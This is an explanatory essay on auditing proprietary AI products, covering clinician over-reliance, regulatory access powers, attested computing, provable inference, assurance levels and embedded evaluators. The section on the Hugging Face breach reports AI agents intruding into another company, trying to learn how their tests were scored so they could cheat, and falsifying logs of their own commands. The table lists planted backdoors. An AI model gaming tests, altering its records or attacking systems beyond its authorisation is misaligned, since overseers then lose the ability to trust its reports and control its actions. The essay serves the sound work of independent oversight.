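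With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But the physicians' resistance to bad advice depended heavily on the citations. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the assistant, and in only 2 of 25 if they did not.

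Their trust had some basis. On questions that three physicians had rated, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But seeing support also made the remaining errors more convincing. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supporting sources, so something else about an answer, such as how plausible it sounded, may have led physicians both to see support and to change their minds. The two groups of cases are also small, though the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance.

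If those rates held in practice, a vendor could make its product more harmful without changing its error rate. Suppose an assistant gives 500 wrong answers to doctors who would have been right without it. If 50 of those answers came with a source that seemed to support them, doctors would abandon the right answer in about 69 of the 500 cases. If a new version attached such sources to 250 of the answers, doctors would do so in about 183 cases. Auditors who counted only wrong answers would rate the two versions equally safe.

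The balance of benefit and harm from AI advice varies between tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts changed their judgment to match contradictory AI advice in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgment in the other 38. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

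Asking the vendor to show the AI's reasons may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A hospital or firm can learn more by testing its own staff. Away from live patients or clients, it could give them past cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong and record their judgment before and after they see that answer. The results would show which kinds of error staff are least likely to catch.

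### What would reveal each defect

The table also includes silent updates and misleading explanations, which a standard audit can miss when its evidence does not match the system in use.

| Defect | Example | What the standard audit shows | Access or data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fault or weak subgroup | A summary tool omits an allergy once in 10,000 records | No failures in 300 tests | Many more cases, especially difficult ones, and logs of live use |
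| Wrong target | A care algorithm predicts cost in place of illness | Accurate predictions of cost for every group | The definition of the target, and health data that do not depend on spending |
| Shortcut | An X-ray model recognises the hospital | A high overall AUROC | Results for each hospital and images from a new one, with internals to suggest what to check |
| Planted backdoor | A loan model approves any application with a secret alteration | Normal accuracy and approval rates | Possibly nothing, since for some models even the weights and training data are not enough |
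| Silent update | A developer changes the model behind a legal tool | Good results for the old version | Version records and repeated reference questions |
| Misleading explanation | A refusal notice names a factor that hardly affected the score | A plausible reason for each refusal | Repeated queries that vary both the named factors and the others |
| Shared errors | Five lenders refuse the same reliable applicants | A tolerable error rate at each lender | The same cases run through several firms' products, and the names of the underlying models |
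| Over-reliance | A doctor drops a correct diagnosis because a wrong one has a citation | The product's error rate without its users | Staff judgments recorded before and after they see the output |

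## Ways to open a proprietary model to inspection without publishing it

Some defects that a standard audit misses would show up only in training data, model internals or records that the vendor keeps private. A reviewer trusted by both sides can examine this material without the vendor publishing it or the bank or hospital seeing it. The reviewer needs a legal right or an agreement that grants access, and procedures that protect the vendor's secrets.

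### When European authorities can demand data, weights or code

Under the EU's AI Act, three kinds of authority can look behind a product's outputs, each on different conditions.

| Who can demand access | Products covered | Data and documents | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | High-risk medical devices, from August 2028 | Training, validation and test data, where its task requires them | The trained model and its parameters, once all other reasonable ways of checking have failed |
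| National market surveillance authority | All high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The same data, and the technical documentation | Source code, if it needs the code to judge compliance and checks of data and documents have proved insufficient |
| European Commission's AI Office | General-purpose models, since August 2026 | Documents and information from the developer | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, if the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |

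If a notified body is dissatisfied with a device maker's tests, it must also run its own. No notified body assesses credit scores, so the market surveillance authority is the main outsider with a right to access the training data. For systems that banks supply or use, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

These powers work better for a product with one maker than for one built through a supply chain. If the lending product in the earlier example misjudges self-employed applicants, the national authority can obtain the vendor's code and records of past loans. But the vendor can't hand over the language model's training data, because it never had them. The AI Office can approach the model's developer, but it enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which don't cover how well a model reads a self-employed applicant's bank statements. The Act also leaves "source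 code" undefined, so a vendor could argue that the term excludes weights.

The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, so the bank will learn the outcome of an inspection, such as an order to correct the product, but will not receive the evidence.

### Direct oversight of companies that banks depend on

Financial regulators can also supervise some technology suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A vendor can offer other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect its other customers' rights.

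The detailed rules under DORA also allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one vendor share an audit team. If 30 banks that use the same credit score split the cost of a thorough €600,000 audit equally, each would pay €20,000, and the vendor would deal with one team instead of 30. The banks could also agree on a common set of questions, though each would still have to test the score on its own borrowers.

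EU supervisors can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system. A lead overseer can then request information from it, inspect its premises and make recommendations. If the company refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four groups train AI models, but the list included no specialist developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Even for the listed companies, the overseer assesses whether services stay secure and available, rather than whether a model's answers are right.

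Similar rules for "critical third parties" have been in force in Britain since January 2025. The Treasury decides which companies they cover, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee those companies' services to financial firms. The regulators can demand information, investigate and commission a report from an outside expert. But a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any company, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

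Under the U.S. Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC can examine services that a company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, without first designating the company. These services include "statistical" functions, a description that fits a credit score well. It is less clear how far the power extends to a developer whose only contract is with the bank's vendor. Examination reports are confidential, so the public might never learn that an AI developer had been examined.

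The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, has no comparable power. Congress gave it temporary authority over vendors to deal with the year-2000 computer problem, but that authority expired at the end of 2001. If a bank and a credit union buy the same score from the same company, only the bank's regulator can examine that company. Hospitals and law firms have no close equivalent to any of these regimes, so their auditors usually have to negotiate access.

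### Supervised review on the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor works at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers. She can read internal documents, question staff and run tests without the weights leaving the building. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports one such review, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

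The review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

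The reviewers learned much more than their readers can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. The reviewers were allowed to disclose the redactions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. A bank that received a similar report on a credit model would at least know which conclusions it had to take on trust. The bank's supervisor could check more of those conclusions by reading the unredacted version.

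### Bringing the auditor's code to the model

On-site review doesn't help when the auditor has data she can't show the vendor. Suppose she wants to test whether a loan model combines harmless-looking inputs into a proxy for race. She has 5,000 loan applications with estimates of each applicant's race. The bank won't share the applications with the vendor, and the vendor won't give her the model's weights. A secure computing environment can let her analyze the model using the applications without either side seeing the other's material.

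The auditor and the vendor first agree on what code the auditor will run and which results may be released. The auditor encrypts the code, the vendor encrypts the model, and both send them to a computer whose processor keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner. Before releasing their keys, both sides check an attestation, a statement signed by the processor that identifies the software the computer has loaded. The auditor's code then runs on the model, and the computer releases only the agreed results. These might be an AUROC for predicting race from the model's intermediate values and the average change in the model's score when the code alters those values.

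The vendor still has to prevent the auditor from copying the model out through the results. Limiting the size of the results protects a large language model well. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, so copying it through reports of ten kilobytes each would take 40 million reports. But a credit model with 2,000 parameters of four bytes each would fit into a single report, so the vendor of a small model has to read the auditor's code and check the results before releasing them.

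The hardware usually slows a model down only modestly, and agreeing on the code causes more delay. The auditor also can't explore freely. For example, nobody would have known in advance to test the collapsed-lung model for its reliance on chest drains. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to such processors could extract their secrets with cheap equipment, so the vendor should not keep the computer in its own building.

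Results from commercial models are scarce. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach included an improvised version of an attested environment, with a person in place of the hardware. OpenAI's agents had communicated by writing entries into a software store, which held about 20 million entries. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators received the 1.2 million that looked like messages and examined the other 18.8 million with the help of an OpenAI researcher. They concluded that the 18.8 million did not look like intentional communication. The investigators were able to answer a narrow question about data they did not hold, but they had to trust an employee of the company under investigation. An attested environment would make most of that trust unnecessary.

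### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show a customer whether the model now answering questions is the one the auditor examined, which neither of these arrangements does. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic staff built with outside researchers.

The provider starts by publishing a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights. The provider cannot later switch to other weights without a new commitment. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed model produced it. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without learning the weights. The team tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The table gives the costs reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources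 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Compute proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one high-end processor |
| Send the proof to the customer | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check the proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Total overhead | About 72 times ordinary use per processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

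A customer could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, since few vendors would pay 72 times as much for every answer. Suppose a law firm receives 10,000 answers a month, and the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of them. If the firm demands proofs for 100 answers, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of picking at least one that the provider can't prove. At 1,024 tokens per answer, the proofs would take one processor about 16 minutes. The statistical tests described earlier would almost certainly miss substitution on this scale.

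The firm must choose the sample after receiving the answers, because otherwise the provider could use the right model only for the sampled answers. The provider must also be able to reproduce each answer exactly, but a small difference in rounding can change a word. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system that fixes every rounding step but does not yet hide the weights.

Proofs are getting faster to generate. In *Sable*'s comparison, zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, while FlashProve took 0.56 per active parameter. Newer hardware accounts for part of this improvement. Proofs for credit models with a few thousand parameters should take far less computation than proofs for language models.

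A valid proof does not show that an answer is correct or fair. It also covers only the model, so a legal research tool could pass even if the vendor's search had missed the leading judgment. If the auditor records the commitment when she tests the model, customers can later use the proof to confirm that they are using the same weights. They also have to trust the software. Pogorelec reports that the FlashProve team does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code match.

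### Four levels of assurance

Buyers reading an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for leading developers |
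| 2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a wider view of the company's risks | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The higher levels require deeper access, which may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some of this access could be limited to a few members of the audit team, who would work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

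On this scale, the standard audit of a bank's credit score or a hospital's summary tool might not reach level 1, because the auditor sees little beyond the vendor's documents. Most buyers don't need level 4, which is meant for developers whose dishonesty could have very serious consequences. A hospital would gain more from a level 2 audit that covered its vendor's training data and the tests the tool failed.

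*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that every finding come with the conditions under which it remains valid and expire when those conditions change. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), conclusions about a model's behaviour become outdated quickly, while conclusions about a company's decision-making last longer. A buyer might therefore accept last year's review of how a vendor handles complaints, but not last year's error rate.

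### What negotiated access achieved after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking skills. The investigation that followed shows what auditors can achieve without legal powers, because OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger the reporting duty in California's law on leading AI developers, which covers only a narrow class of critical incidents and mostly excludes behaviour during testing.

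Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, first went to OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July. They worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out limitations in this material, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a much simpler search for agents that used the main message board.

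The larger collection changed their understanding of "PHASEONE", a term common in the messages. They had thought it referred to a stage of the agents' project, but on the third visit they discovered it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had had only two days and a selection made by the company, they would have published a mistaken account even though no one had lied to them. A bank validator who receives a vendor's sample of test cases runs the same risk.

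According to the final report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, trying to find out how a program scored their tests so that they could cheat. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own commands, apparently as a small experiment. Auditors of AI agents therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter.

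The investigators were limited mainly in what they could ask. The seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

Readers have to rely on OpenAI for an account of how it responded. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff linked the activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed hacking tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The account is candid, but a customer deciding whether to rely on OpenAI would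 want an outsider to have checked it. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but that is different from an independent public assessment.

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the main model, so neither they nor its own researchers could use it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would repeat its behavior. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR acknowledges that the agents doing this analysis were often unreliable and hard to check.

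The redactions weakened the public report less than the terms allowed. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private report. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Negotiated access produced good evidence on the agreed questions, mainly because OpenAI chose to cooperate, whereas a company with more to hide could have stopped cooperating after the first two days.

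### Who pays the auditor, and who can send her away

Most of the certificates and security reports in a vendor's file come from auditors who depend on the vendor for income and so have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between audit and industry jobs. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects the accountants of American listed companies.

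Refusing payment helps but does not make an auditor independent. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR acknowledged in its report that the investigators knew harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The need for future invitations can therefore give an unpaid auditor much the same incentive that a paid auditor has when seeking another contract.

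Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), critical suppliers pay fees that cover the cost of supervising them, but they can't choose the overseer or end the inspection. A similar levy on AI vendors could pay for their audits, with a regulator or a group of customers choosing the auditor.

Some researchers want auditors to work permanently inside AI developers. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access like employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations for a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of them is sending six people for four months and can publicly explain the limits on its work.

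Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit, have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can read the models' raw reasoning and use at least one unreleased model. They take no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. They cannot publish results about unreleased models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. They can publish which requests OpenAI refused, which gives the company some reason to grant requests.

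Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Both points seem fair. A six-week visit can reveal a good deal, but it is much more like a negotiated investigation than permanent supervision.

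Resident bank examiners see a bank's problems develop over years, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. Permanent examiners at an AI developer could have the same advantages. But familiarity can make examiners less critical. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. American law now makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they supervised. AI examiners would need at least that restriction, because developers can offer very high salaries.

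Permanent examiners make most sense at the few developers whose models underlie thousands of products, provided the examiners have a legal right to be there. They would be too expensive for a small company that sells legal research software, where a pooled audit every year or after a major change would be more practical. Neither arrangement would replace outside auditors who can test a model without the developer's invitation. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent auditors with little access. The Michigan doctors who tested Epic's sepsis model belonged to the second group, and no vendor could redact their findings.
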